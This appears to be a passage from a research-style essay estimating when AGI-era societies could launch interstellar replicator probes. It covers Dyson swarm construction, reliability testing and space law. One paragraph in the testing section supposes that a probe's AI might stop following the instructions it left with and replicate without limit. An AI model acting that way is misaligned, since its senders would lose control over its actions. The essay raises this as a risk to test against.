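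### How long each kind of probe has to wait

If a society again spends at most a thousandth of its yearly energy on one craft, and its launcher is 50% efficient, the present energy supply would be enough to send a replicator of up to about 56 kilograms at a tenth of light speed. An industry at Earth's 1% heat level, 1,200 terawatts, could send one of about three tonnes. A 500-tonne replicator would require about 180,000 terawatts, more than all the sunlight Earth absorbs, so most of that industry would have to be in space.

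The energy supply, then, need not delay the light replicator after AGI, and its departure depends on how long the design, the launcher and the tests take. The heavy one needs about 13 doublings of world energy supply. These would take 18 to 29 years after full automation if the first two follow Binder's path, each of the others takes one to two years, and industry grows as fast in space as on Earth. A society willing to devote a much larger share of its energy to the launch could go sooner. At 1,200 terawatts, the heavy launch would take 55 days of total energy output, which a determined government could spread over several years if its launcher accelerated the craft slowly.

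Even 180,000 terawatts is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so launching a single heavy replicator requires a large industry in space but nothing close to a full Dyson swarm. A full swarm becomes important for Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic fleet. The fission-powered version of that fleet would use about half an hour of a full swarm's output with 30-gram replicators, or 938 years of it with 500-tonne replicators.

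## How long a Dyson swarm takes to build

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a full Dyson swarm needs about 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres of collectors, more than 80 million times the surface area of Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg published the best-known plan for building one, and Stone based his estimate of 20 to 60 years partly on their model. Their estimate of 31 years depends mostly on how long factories take to make each collector and leaves out waste heat.

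### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg would build the swarm from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and contains a lot of iron. Machines on the planet dig up material, and electromagnetic launchers throw it into space. Factories turn it into mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. The finished collectors beam power back to Mercury, where it lifts more material. The plan makes five assumptions:

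1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that hits them to Mercury as usable power.
2. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the available energy lifts material off the planet. The rest breaks chemical bonds, processes material or goes to waste.
4. Turning the material into collectors and putting them into the right orbits takes five years.
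5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

If half of Mercury's mass were spread over the whole sphere, the collectors would weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. On these assumptions, the machines finish taking the planet apart after 31 years and 85 days, removing most of the mass in the last four years. Processing the final batch takes another five years, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

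Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. A full swarm with the assumed efficiency would produce that much energy in about four hours, and ten times as much, enough to cover the processing and waste as well, in less than two days. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports an objection from the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, whose estimate of 174 years to recover the energy spent on dismantling Mercury is far too high for a full swarm.

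### Why processing time sets the pace

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts. It delivers 3,000 watts, of which 300 go into lifting. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so 300 watts can lift roughly 1,060 kilograms a year. Half of that is usable, which is enough for 135 square metres of new collector. The plan then comes down to one equation:

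dA/dt = g × A(t − d)

Here A is the area of collectors in service, d is the processing time in years, and g is the area of new collector that each square metre can supply with material in a year. The collectors that enter service today are made of material that the swarm lifted d years ago, when it was smaller. If lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes nine megajoules, g is 135. The energy needed falls as the planet shrinks and its gravity weakens, and the average over the whole of Mercury is 5.5 megajoules per kilogram, which gives a g of about 222. Once the growth rate is steady, its yearly value λ follows the same rule as delayed growth on Earth, λ = g × e^(−λd), and the doubling time is 0.69 / λ years.

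| Processing time | Doubling time | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | About 8 months | 33–36 years |
| 1 year | Just over 2 months | 9–10 years |
| 1 month | 10–12 days | 17–21 months |

The first row is close to the published 31 years. A collector can lift the material for another like it in less than three days, but the new collector takes five years to arrive. More sunlight therefore helps little. If every collector could lift ten times as much, the job would still take about 24 years, whereas reducing the five-year processing time to one year would cut it to ten. Starting with 1,000 square kilometres of panels instead of one would save only about seven years.

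Armstrong and Sandberg justify the five-year delay only by pointing out that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit. If factories in space could work as quickly as the ones Binder designed for solar power on Earth, the delay would be closer to a month. Leaving waste heat aside, the plan could therefore take anywhere from two years to four decades.

### The heat limit

Lifting a planet into space also heats it. Launchers, motors and power receivers all lose some energy as heat, which Mercury can only radiate away. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all the Sun's output went to Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it. The plan never sends that much, because most of the material is still being processed when the digging ends, and the collectors in service by then would be sending about 10^24 watts. If only a tenth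 of this became heat on the ground, the surface would reach about 12,000 K, twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the planet's core might be a problem, but they don't calculate the waste heat.

A surface at 1,000 K (about 730°C) radiates 57 kilowatts per square metre, or 4.2 × 10^18 watts from the whole of Mercury. If each joule of work done lifting material leaves a joule of waste heat on the planet, removing all of Mercury at that temperature takes about 13,000 years, or about 22,000 once the shrinking surface is taken into account. Ignoring the shrinkage, it would take 840 years at 2,000 K, roughly where Mercury's rock and iron melt, and about 50 years at 4,000 K, roughly the melting point of the most heat-resistant material known. Ordinary electronics fail well below 1,000 K, so even the slowest of these options requires unusual machines.

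People raised this problem long before Armstrong and Sandberg's paper. In *SPACE*, a message to a mailing list, Bradbury (1999) claimed that nanotechnology could dismantle Mercury in 11 days. Another member, Eugene Leitl, objected that the surface would become too hot for machines. In his reply, *Planetary Dismantlement* (1999), Bradbury suggested putting radiators on top of tall diamond towers, launching the material while still molten, or vaporizing the planet and collecting the vapour on a surrounding shell. He thought the problem was solvable but conceded that it needed more detailed calculations. His unpublished work later inspired Armstrong and Sandberg's plan.

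Keeping Mercury's disassembly on the original schedule at 1,000 K would require radiators with more than 20,000 times the planet's surface area, even if only a tenth of the power became heat. Storing the heat underground wouldn't help much, because it would penetrate only about 25 metres of rock in ten years. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests a more promising method, throwing material a few hundred metres up and catching it with heavy passing satellites. The satellites would absorb most of the heat and radiate it in space, but nobody has worked out whether they would survive the impacts.

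The limit rules out dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years unless some such method works, but it doesn't rule out a swarm, which needs far less material.

### Thinner collectors and asteroids

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated 3.92 kilograms per square metre by dividing up the available mass. They expect the actual mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by stiffer struts. An iron film that thin weighs about eight grams per square metre. The table shows how much material a full swarm at Mercury's distance would need if half of what the machines dig up is usable. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* cites a mass of 2.39 × 10^21 kilograms for the asteroid belt.

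| Collector weight per square metre | Material to mine | Share of Mercury | Compared with the asteroid belt | Heat-limited time on Mercury at 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.92 kg | 3.3 × 10^23 kg | All | 138 times | 22,000 years |
| 100 g | 8.4 × 10^21 kg | 2.6% | 3.5 times | 570 years |
| 10 g | 8.4 × 10^20 kg | 0.26% | 35% | 57 years |
| 1 g | 8.4 × 10^19 kg | 0.026% | 3.5% | 6 years |

At one gram per square metre, the finished swarm would weigh about 1/7,800 as much as Mercury. Collectors can't be much lighter than that, because sunlight would push them away. A formula in *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) implies that the limit is about 0.8 grams per square metre for a flat black collector and about 1.5 grams for a perfect mirror facing the Sun. Ten grams, including struts, heat engines and transmitters, is therefore a more reasonable target, though still ambitious. Building the swarm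 at that weight using Mercury alone would take about six decades.

Asteroids avoid most of the heat problem because they are small and far apart. For bodies of the same density, the energy needed to take one apart rises with the fifth power of its radius, while the surface area that radiates heat rises only with the square. On the same assumptions as for Mercury, machines could take apart Ceres, the largest asteroid, in about 15 years with its surface at 1,000 K. An asteroid 100 kilometres in radius would take less than two months. Ceres has just enough material for a full swarm at ten grams per square metre.

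Sunlight at Ceres is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, but lifting a kilogram off Ceres takes only about a seventieth as much energy. The energy needed for refining is harder to reduce. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan allows about 80 megajoules per kilogram for everything except lifting, far more than it takes to leave Ceres, so refineries would have to float free with their own radiators. Refining the material for the ten-gram swarm over ten years would take radiators with only about a twenty-millionth of the swarm's area, if they ran at 1,000 K.

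The trip from Ceres to Mercury's orbit takes about a year on an efficient path, which counts as part of the processing time. Builders could avoid some of this delay by multiplying their factories in the asteroid belt first and sending collectors inward later. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone called the disassembly of Mercury unlikely. With asteroids and thin films, building a full swarm within a few decades is physically plausible again, provided that factories can process the material quickly.

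### What a partial swarm yields

Human energy use would have to double 44 times from its present level to match the Sun's total output. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs 55 doublings because its first square kilometre of panels yields only three gigawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors. The final doublings add almost all the power, but a swarm becomes useful long before then. The next table assumes that the collectors turn a third of the light into useful power and that growth stays exponential to the end.

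| Share of sunlight captured | Useful power compared with present human use | Doublings left | Time left at 8 months each | Time left at 1 month each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 6,300 times | 30 | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| One millionth | 6.3 million times | 20 | 13 years | 20 months |
| 0.1% | 6.3 billion times | 10 | 7 years | 10 months |
| 1% | 63 billion times | 6.6 | 4.4 years | 7 months |
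| 10% | 630 billion times | 3.3 | 2.2 years | 3 months |

A swarm that captures a billionth of the Sun's light provides about as much power as the sunlight Earth absorbs. A society would need roughly one and a half times that power to launch a 500-tonne replicator using a thousandth of its yearly energy. At the pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, such a launch could happen almost 20 years before the swarm was complete.

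The heat limit also matters much less for a partial swarm. With the original heavy collectors, lifting material off Mercury would heat the planet to 1,000 K about 26 years into the plan, when the swarm was only one three-millionth of its full size but already supplied about two million times present human energy use. If the machines kept working at the highest rate the heat allowed, they could dig up the material for a 0.1% swarm in another 22 years.

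The last few doublings would probably be slower because collectors would start to shade each other. If builders placed collectors at random with a total area equal to the whole sphere, overlaps would let 37% of the light escape. Catching 95% would take three times the area. A swarm inside Earth's orbit would also shade Earth, but builders could prevent this by turning collectors edge-on as they passed between Earth and the Sun. Only about one collector in 70,000 would need to be edge-on at any moment.

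Growth cannot continue at the same pace after the swarm is finished. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* points out that further exponential growth would need the energy of other stars, and the civilization would have to reach them faster and faster. If energy use had been doubling every year, the next doubling would need the energy of a second Sun within a year, but the nearest other star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away and much dimmer than the Sun.

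### Factories and materials

All these calculations assume self-replicating factories in space. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) considers a fully independent factory to be so far beyond current technology that perhaps only a civilization with a Dyson sphere would build one. It instead proposes a colony that is guided by people and imports expensive equipment from Earth in its early stages. AGI could replace the human guidance, but the colony would still need the imports. Without self-replication, the work would be far too slow. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) estimates that thousands of robots would need many centuries to build one large habitat.

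A 1993 article in *Space Solar Power Review Vol 12 Num 3&4* describes a plan for asteroids in which space factories copy themselves in three months and then build 10,000 more, with engines to carry them to other asteroids. It assumes something very like AGI, with intelligence that costs nothing beyond $3 billion for computers. At one copy every three months, 44 doublings would take 11 years. The three months is also an assumption, like Armstrong and Sandberg's five years, and no one has tested either with a working factory.

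Less ambitious technology gives a much smaller swarm. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* proposes making 5.5 billion satellites on Mars and launching them into Martian orbit. Construction could start by 2040, and within fifty years the swarm would supply 18.35 terawatts, which was the world's power consumption in 2019 and is about one part in 21 trillion of the Sun's output. In the paper's preprint, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), exponential growth begins only after 115 years if the builders put 30% of the power back into construction, and doesn't begin within 125 years if they put back 10%. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that all the power is reinvested. A society that wanted to use some of the energy during construction might reinvest less.

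The machines building a full-scale swarm would have to make practically everything in space, including computer chips, because importing even a tiny fraction of its mass from Earth would be a serious problem. At ten grams per square metre, the swarm would weigh 4.2 × 10^20 kilograms. A millionth of that is 420 billion tonnes, more than 200 times the world's yearly steel production.

The build time also depends on the type of collector. According to Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse*, the physicist Ian Marius Peters calculated that a partial swarm of solar panels beyond Mars would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, far more than Earth's crust contains. That is probably about five times as much as Mercury contains. To limit Earth's warming to 3°C, Peters placed the swarm 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, where a full sphere would have 30 times the area of one at Mercury's orbit.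 A swarm of iron mirrors with heat engines, placed closer to the Sun, would avoid most of the need for silicon but would require another way to manage the swarm's effects on Earth's climate.

Stone worried about a shortage of argon for ion thrusters, but thin collectors could steer with sunlight instead. At Mercury's distance, light pressure could change the speed of a ten-gram collector by up to about 95 kilometres a second in a year, more than enough to move it between orbits. It could change the speed of Armstrong and Sandberg's heavy collectors by only up to about 240 metres a second in the same time.

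Before any of this can start, the first machines have to reach Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mining operation there with today's technology, although it would be expensive. No spacecraft has landed on Mercury intact. NASA's Messenger probe took more than six years to reach orbit around it because the probe flew past planets repeatedly to save fuel. A direct trip takes about three and a half months but needs a much more powerful rocket. If the first factory failed, each replacement could delay the start of growth by months or years.

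### Keeping the collectors from colliding

Lacki calculated how soon collectors would hit each other if nobody steered them. For completely random orbits in a thick shell, the average time before a collector's first collision is roughly:

t = P / (2πF)

P is the orbital period, and F is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere. At Earth's distance, a full swarm has a P of one year and an F of 1, giving a collision time of 0.16 years, or about two months. The swarm would break up much sooner, because collisions at tens of kilometres a second produce fragments that can shatter more collectors. In Lacki's simulations, this cascade grinds down the swarm in 0.0063 years, a little over two days. For a 0.1% swarm, the collision time is 160 years, and the cascade would take about six years if the ratio of cascade time to collision time stayed the same.

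A sensible builder would avoid random orbits. Lacki recommends nested circular belts, each tilted slightly more than the last so that neighbours move in nearly the same direction. Only a limited number of belts can fit without crossing, and a dense swarm may well need more. Collectors would then have to pass through gaps in other belts at exactly the right time.

An orderly swarm would last much longer without guidance, but Jupiter would eventually destroy it. Jupiter's gravity turns circular orbits tilted more than 39 degrees from Jupiter's orbit into elongated ones that cut across the other belts. In *Dust to Dust*, Lacki (2026) estimates that a full cycle of this change takes around 150,000 years for a collector at Earth's distance from the Sun. The builders could prevent it with small, continual corrections, and Lacki thinks sunlight alone may provide enough thrust. They could also remove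 Jupiter, which would take decades of the Sun's energy output.

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) accepts that a swarm could be built within decades but doubts that anyone could maintain a large one for long, because it would need constant steering and asteroids would endanger it. Very light collectors might need less steering. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) uses a simplified model to show that a dense cloud of reflectors, held up by sunlight rather than orbiting, can in principle stabilize itself. Lacki calls this an "elegant solution" but warns that worn surfaces or faulty steering could upset the balance.

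A swarm that only has to power launches doesn't need to last a million years, and building it safely is more urgent. If it doubles every eight months, a swarm at Mercury's distance grows from 1% to full size in less than five years. Over that time, the collision time for unsteered collectors in random orbits falls from nearly four years to two weeks. By the end, the guidance system would have to handle a hundred times as many collectors, with much less time to correct a mistake.

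## Testing probes that must work unattended for decades or centuries

If engineers had to run a copy of a probe for as long as its flight before trusting the design, testing alone would delay the first launch by 42 years for a trip to Proxima Centauri at 10% of light speed, or by 420 years at 1%. In practice, they commit to long missions much sooner. In *Humanity's Journey to Interstellar Space*, McNutt, Paul and colleagues (2021) at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned Interstellar Probe, a spacecraft that would leave the solar system and work for 50 years. They thought it could be ready to launch by the start of 2030, which left about eight years for design, construction and testing.

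### Failure rates and survival

If a machine is as likely to fail in one year as in any other, its chance of surviving is:

R = exp(−λt)

If a probe's failure rate is constant, a 90% chance of lasting 100 years requires a rate of about 0.00105 failures per year, or one failure in 950 years of running. A 99% chance requires one in almost 10,000 years.

Having many parts makes this much harder. If a probe stops working when any one of its parts fails, the failure rates of the parts add up. For a probe with 1,000 such parts to have a 90% chance of surviving the century, each part can have only about a one in 10,000 chance of failing in that time. If each part's chance of failing were one in 1,000, the probe's chance of surviving would be 37%.

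Spares help less on long missions than on short ones. The *Tri-Agency Reliability Engineering Post Mission Disposal and Extension Assessment Guidance Addendum* calculates the reliability of a hypothetical satellite's communication system. Each of the system's six kinds of equipment has between a 97.2% and a 99.9% chance of lasting 15 years, which gives the whole system a 96% chance. At the same failure rates, the system would have only an 18% chance of lasting a century. Most of the drop comes from the signal amplifiers. The satellite carries six and needs four. Two spares are nearly always enough for 15 years, but over 100 years there is an 80% chance that more than two amplifiers fail.

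Majority voting has a similar weakness. Some spacecraft run three copies of a computer and accept whatever answer two of them agree on. Once each copy's chance of still working falls below 50%, the trio is less reliable than a single computer.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose engineers run copies of a probe and none fails. They want 95% confidence that a probe has at least a 90% chance of lasting 100 years. The total running time T therefore has to be long enough that probes with exactly a 90% chance would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

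exp(−λT) = 0.05

T is about 2,840 unit-years, where a unit-year is one copy running for one year. Engineers could run 285 copies for ten years, or ten times as many for one year. If one copy fails, they need about 4,500 unit-years instead. An automated economy could build enough copies even of a heavy replicator, since 285 of them at 500 tonnes each would weigh about as much as one large loaded cargo ship.

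Engineers can swap years for copies like this only if the failure rate is constant, and it often isn't. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Deep Space Satellites and Launch Vehicles* found that deep-space craft as a whole tend to fail early, while certain groups of them fail mainly by wearing out. McNutt and colleagues give part of their longevity analysis to the reasons why constant-rate models are invalid. A more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, allows for ageing:

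R = exp[−(t/η)^β]

Here η sets how long the machine typically lasts. The exponent β is below 1 if the failure rate falls with age, 1 if it stays constant, and above 1 if it rises. The table shows how many copies must all survive a test to prove the same thing as before.

| β | Failure rate | Copies in a 10-year test | Copies in a 50-year test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls with age | 90 | 40 |
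| 1 | Constant | 285 | 57 |
| 2 | Rises in proportion to age | 2,840 | 114 |
| 3 | Rises with the square of age | 28,400 | 227 |

Engineers don't know β in advance, and a test without failures tells them little about it. Suppose a design has a β of 3 and only a 5% chance of lasting a century. If engineers ran 285 copies for ten years, there would still be a 43% chance that none would fail and they would wrongly conclude that the design was reliable. Testing more copies can't fully make up for such a short test. Engineers also need to test old machines, or find a way to age new ones quickly, to learn what fails with age.

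### Ageing parts in an oven

Many parts wear out through slow chemical changes that go faster when hot. The Arrhenius formula gives the speed-up:

speed-up = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

T_use and T_test are the flight and oven temperatures in kelvin. E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly a process depends on temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10^−5 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The next table compares an oven at 400 K (127°C) with a flight at 300 K (27°C).

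| Activation energy | One year in the oven stands for | Oven time needed for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 18 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.5 eV | 126 years | 9.5 months |
| 0.7 eV | 870 years | 6 weeks |

Each figure applies to only one process. If a chip has one failure process with an activation energy of 0.7 eV and another at 0.3 eV, six weeks in the oven simulates a century of the first but only about two years of the second. Engineers can measure a process's activation energy by testing at several temperatures, but they have to know that the process exists. The heat can also cause damage that would never happen in flight, such as softening a plastic.

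Radiation damage needs separate tests because heat does not reproduce it. Laboratories can deliver decades' worth of radiation in days, but some transistors degrade more under a slow dose than under the same dose given quickly, so a fast test can underestimate the damage. Collisions with dust are harder to reproduce. At a tenth of light speed, a grain weighing a millionth of a gram would hit with the energy of about 100 grams of TNT, and no laboratory can fire such a grain at close to that speed.

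Oven tests on single parts also miss failures that involve several parts at once. As Voyager 1's plutonium decays, for example, the craft has less power and gets colder. If its propellant froze, the thrusters could no longer keep the antenna pointed at Earth, even though the antenna still worked.

Software faults usually appear when a program encounters a situation nobody planned for, and they don't depend on age or temperature. AGI should help most with these faults, because it could simulate enormous numbers of flights and because computers can check proofs that a program meets its specification. However, the specification can still be wrong about the conditions the probe will encounter.

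### The Voyagers after 49 years

NASA designed the two Voyagers, the longest-running spacecraft, for a mission of four and a half years, according to Centauri Dreams. They have lasted 49 years, but only with help from Earth. In November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped returning usable data. The National Academies' *Keeping Voyager Alive* (2026) describes how engineers traced the fault to damaged memory, split up the affected software and moved the pieces elsewhere in the computer. Normal science operations did not resume until June 2024.

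NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that this September engineers had to swap three devices at once to save power while keeping Voyager 1 warm enough. In October its signal disappeared for 48 hours and came back before anyone had sent a command. One group of thrusters had gone offline, and the onboard computers had switched to the backups by themselves.

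Then, in mid-November, Voyager 1 began sending a radio signal with no data in it. In *Light-day journey*, Foust (2026) quotes the project manager as confident that the data will return, although sending a message and getting a reply now takes two days. He also reports that a diaphragm in a fuel tank is breaking up and could disable the thrusters. In *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, Tangermann (2026) writes that NASA had no progress to announce on 27 November.

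*Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) notes that Voyager 2, including its belt-driven tape recorder, still worked after 42 years, and considers it plausible that advanced probes could last ten to a hundred times longer. The Voyagers prove that 1970s hardware can survive for half a century, but two survivors out of two are weak evidence about the average craft. If each craft had only a 22% chance of lasting 49 years, both would still survive about one time in 20. The Voyagers are also the best performers among many spacecraft, chosen as examples because they lasted.

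Engineers normally accept considerable risk on much shorter flights. *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007) gives a design goal of an 85% chance of success for a roughly ten-year mission to Pluto, and the spacecraft's designers needed many duplicate parts to meet that goal. At a constant failure rate, an 85% chance of success over ten years becomes 51% over 42 years and 20% over a century.

*The Interstellar Probe Study* (2020) lists the stability of the ground system and the handover between generations of staff among the challenges of the 50-year mission APL was planning. AGI would largely remove the staffing problem. An AGI on board could also move software out of damaged memory, as engineers did for Voyager 1, without waiting for instructions from Earth.

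Onboard intelligence can't stop the power source from decaying, but engineers can calculate that loss without a test. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of 88 years, so 72% of it would remain after a 42-year flight and less than 4% after a 420-year flight. Americium-241 gives less heat per gram, but about half of it would remain after 420 years.

### Self-repair

The designers of Daedalus, the fusion-powered flyby probe, assumed the probe could repair itself, according to Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019). Robots called wardens would have maintained it during its flight of about 50 years, but nobody has built anything like them.

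Repair could make a probe much more reliable. If a probe needs one working pump and carries two, each of which lasts 50 years on average, there is a 25% chance that at least one still works after a century without repair. If a robot can replace a broken pump in about a month, the probe loses both only if the second fails while the first is being replaced. Its chance of having a working pump throughout the century is then over 99%. It would use about four replacement pumps, so it would have to carry them or recycle the broken ones. A replicator already has machines that can make most of its own parts, although it can't collect raw material between the stars.

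If a probe can repair itself, engineers need to show that it can detect and replace a failed pump, rather than that a pump lasts a century. They can test this in weeks by breaking pumps on purpose. The remaining danger is a fault that the repair robots can't detect or reach, or one that stops the robots.

Chips are too small for a robot to mend, but they may be able to repair themselves. In 2016, engineers from NASA and the South Korean university KAIST presented a transistor that heats itself to undo radiation damage. Such transistors would be especially useful in very light probes. *The Andromeda Study* (2017) proposes keeping a tiny craft in hibernation for most of its flight, which reduces wear but doesn't stop radiation. If the craft woke occasionally to heat its chips, it could remove some of the damage before too much built up.

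### Test flights and large numbers

Builders can test the last stage of the mission close to home. They could land a replicator on an asteroid, leave it alone for several years and see whether it builds a working copy. If it fails, they can go and inspect it, which they could not do at Proxima Centauri.

Testing the cruise is different because it requires the real launcher. At a tenth of light speed, a craft covers a tenth of a light year in a year, so 42 craft flying for one year together cover as much distance as one craft flying to Proxima. Dust is as likely to hit a new probe as an old one, so for this hazard, testing more probes can substitute for testing them longer. If about 1,200 craft each flew for a year without a loss, engineers could be 95% confident that at least 90% of probes would survive the dust on the whole trip, provided that space near the Sun is typical of the route.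 But anyone who can launch 1,200 craft at that speed might as well aim them at Proxima, making the test flights interstellar launches too.

Sending many probes can replace some of the testing. If each has a 10% chance of success, 44 of them give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. At 50% each, seven are enough, while at 1% it takes 459. Launching 44 one-tonne craft at a tenth of light speed would take as much energy as the world now uses in about 23 days. Launching 44 500-tonne replicators would take nearly 400 years of that energy use. A society with heavy probes would therefore have more reason to test them first than one that could send dozens of unreliable light ones.

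This arithmetic assumes that the probes fail independently. *Relaying Swarms of Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (2020) makes the same assumption in calculating how a line of probes could pass messages back to Earth by skipping over failed ones. If each probe has a 10% chance of failing and messages can skip two failed probes in a row, the line breaks at any given place only if three adjacent probes fail, which has a one in 1,000 chance.

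Probes built to the same design can share the same flaw. A 10% chance of success might mean that about one probe in ten succeeds, or it might mean that there is a 90% chance the design has a fault that makes every copy fail. In the second case, sending 44 probes is no better than sending one. Sending several different designs would help, and so would spacing out the launches so that builders can learn from earlier probes before sending later ones.

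Sending more probes also increases the risk that one will arrive but behave badly. A damaged replicator might copy itself without limit, or its AI might stop following the instructions it left with. If each probe that arrives has a 1% chance of behaving badly, the chance that at least one of 44 will do so is 36%. A dead probe wastes some energy, but a replicator out of control could spread to other stars. A careful sender would therefore devote more testing to how the probe behaves when damaged than to whether it arrives.

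### How many years testing adds

A reasonable programme for a cautious sender starts with oven and radiation tests on parts while the probe is still being designed, so these tests add little time. Several hundred complete probes then run for five to ten years, some on the ground and some in deep space. During the same years, a few replicators on asteroids build copies of themselves, which build further copies. If engineers find a serious fault, redesigning the part and repeating some of the tests could take another three to five years. Including any redesign, testing adds roughly eight to fifteen years after the first complete design. Twenty years would be more realistic for a flight of several centuries, because parts would be more likely to wear out. These figures are judgements, but even twenty years is far shorter than such a flight.

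A sender willing to see many probes fail could launch unproven ones after a few months of basic checks, or at most a year or two, and send better ones later. It might do this for fear that a rival would launch first.

A middle option is to launch after two to five years and keep testing identical probes at home. When those tests turned up problems, the sender could radio software corrections to the probes, which would still have most of their 42-year flight ahead. The sender could not change the hardware, so tests before launch should concentrate on parts that neither software nor robots can fix. For light, cheap probes, this seems better than waiting fifteen years, as long as the sender has already dealt with the risk of a runaway replicator.

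Testing delays the launch only if everything else is ready. A 500-tonne replicator may have to wait 18 to 29 years after full automation for enough energy, and a fifteen-year test programme could be completed in that time if the design were finished early. A light replicator has no such wait, so testing could delay its launch by a decade or more.

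## Political, legal and economic delays

No treaty mentions interstellar probes. The closest is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds more than 110 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It would do little to delay a probe that has passed its tests. Most of the delay would have to come from national licensing, new agreements or a lack of interest.

### What space law covers

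Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars "national appropriation" of outer space and celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation. The treaty applies at any distance, so a country could not annex a planet of Proxima Centauri by landing a probe there. (The Moon Agreement of 1979, which the main space powers never joined, covers only the solar system.) But Article I leaves every state free to explore and use space, so a country could still send a probe.

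It is less clear whether a probe that turns an asteroid into copies of itself has appropriated the asteroid under the Outer Space Treaty. Lawyers disagree about this even for mining near Earth. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, without claiming the bodies for the United States. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the US and seven partners signed in 2020 and dozens of countries have joined since, also treat extraction as distinct from appropriation. They cover the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. Taking Mercury apart for a Dyson swarm would be much harder to defend as extraction, because Article I of the treaty also promises free access to all areas of celestial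 bodies, and dismantling the planet would end that access.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires private activities in space to have "authorization and continuing supervision" from a state. A company needs permission from its own government, but a government doesn't need permission from anyone else. Supervision would have little effect at Proxima Centauri, because an order to stop would take more than four years to arrive.

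Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes states liable for damage that objects they launch cause to other countries or their citizens, such as when a rocket falls on a city or hits a satellite. At an uninhabited star, a probe could cause no such damage until a second country's probe arrived. If the probe built copies of itself there, it isn't obvious that any state would be liable for what the copies did, because nobody launched them from Earth.

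Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies, and to consult other countries before doing anything that might seriously interfere with their activities in space. A 200-gigawatt launch laser that could blind satellites would surely require consultation. But the other countries could not veto it, and any state could leave the treaty on one year's notice.

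### Contamination, nuclear fuel and licences

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes planetary protection rules that turn the contamination clause into practical limits. For example, a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa should have less than a one in 10,000 chance of contaminating the ocean there. The rules have no legal force of their own, although NASA and other agencies follow them, and they don't list any destinations outside the solar system. They also deal mainly with microbes. Few microbes on a probe would survive decades of cosmic radiation, but a replicator that mined a planet with life could do far more harm than microbes.

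Launches that carry nuclear fuel get closer review. A 2019 US presidential memorandum sorts them into three tiers by risk, and government launches in the highest tier need White House approval. That tier includes the launch of any reactor that uses highly enriched uranium, which a small fission rocket would almost certainly need. Flying a rocket driven by nuclear explosions, a design engineers have studied since the 1950s, would violate the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

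American launch licences, issued by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cover only launches from Earth. They would not apply if robots built a probe from asteroid material and launched it with an electromagnetic launcher in space. The US would still have to authorize the mission under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but it would need another way to do so.

| Step | Legal position |
|---|---|
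| Claiming another star's planets as national territory | The Outer Space Treaty forbids it |
| Driving a probe with nuclear explosions | The 1963 test ban forbids it to countries that joined |
| Private launch from the US | Needs an FAA licence, plus a separate licence for radio |
| US government launch with highly enriched uranium | Needs White House approval |
| Private departure from a base in space | Needs a state's authorization, but US launch licences don't apply |
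| Firing a laser that might harm satellites | Needs consultation with other countries, but not their consent |
| Building copies at another star | No specific rule |
| Number of probes, and which stars they go to | No rule |

### Proposals to wait

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying space settlement and the large-scale use of space resources, so that people don't have to make permanent decisions in a hurry. The limits could be bans, a requirement for multilateral approval, or norms, and could apply to objects in orbit, to resources elsewhere in the solar system, or to everything beyond it. It also suggests that any new space law could include a clause that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allows it only for verified scientific purposes. Forethought thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today, because the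 governments and companies concerned seem to regard rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years as extremely unlikely.

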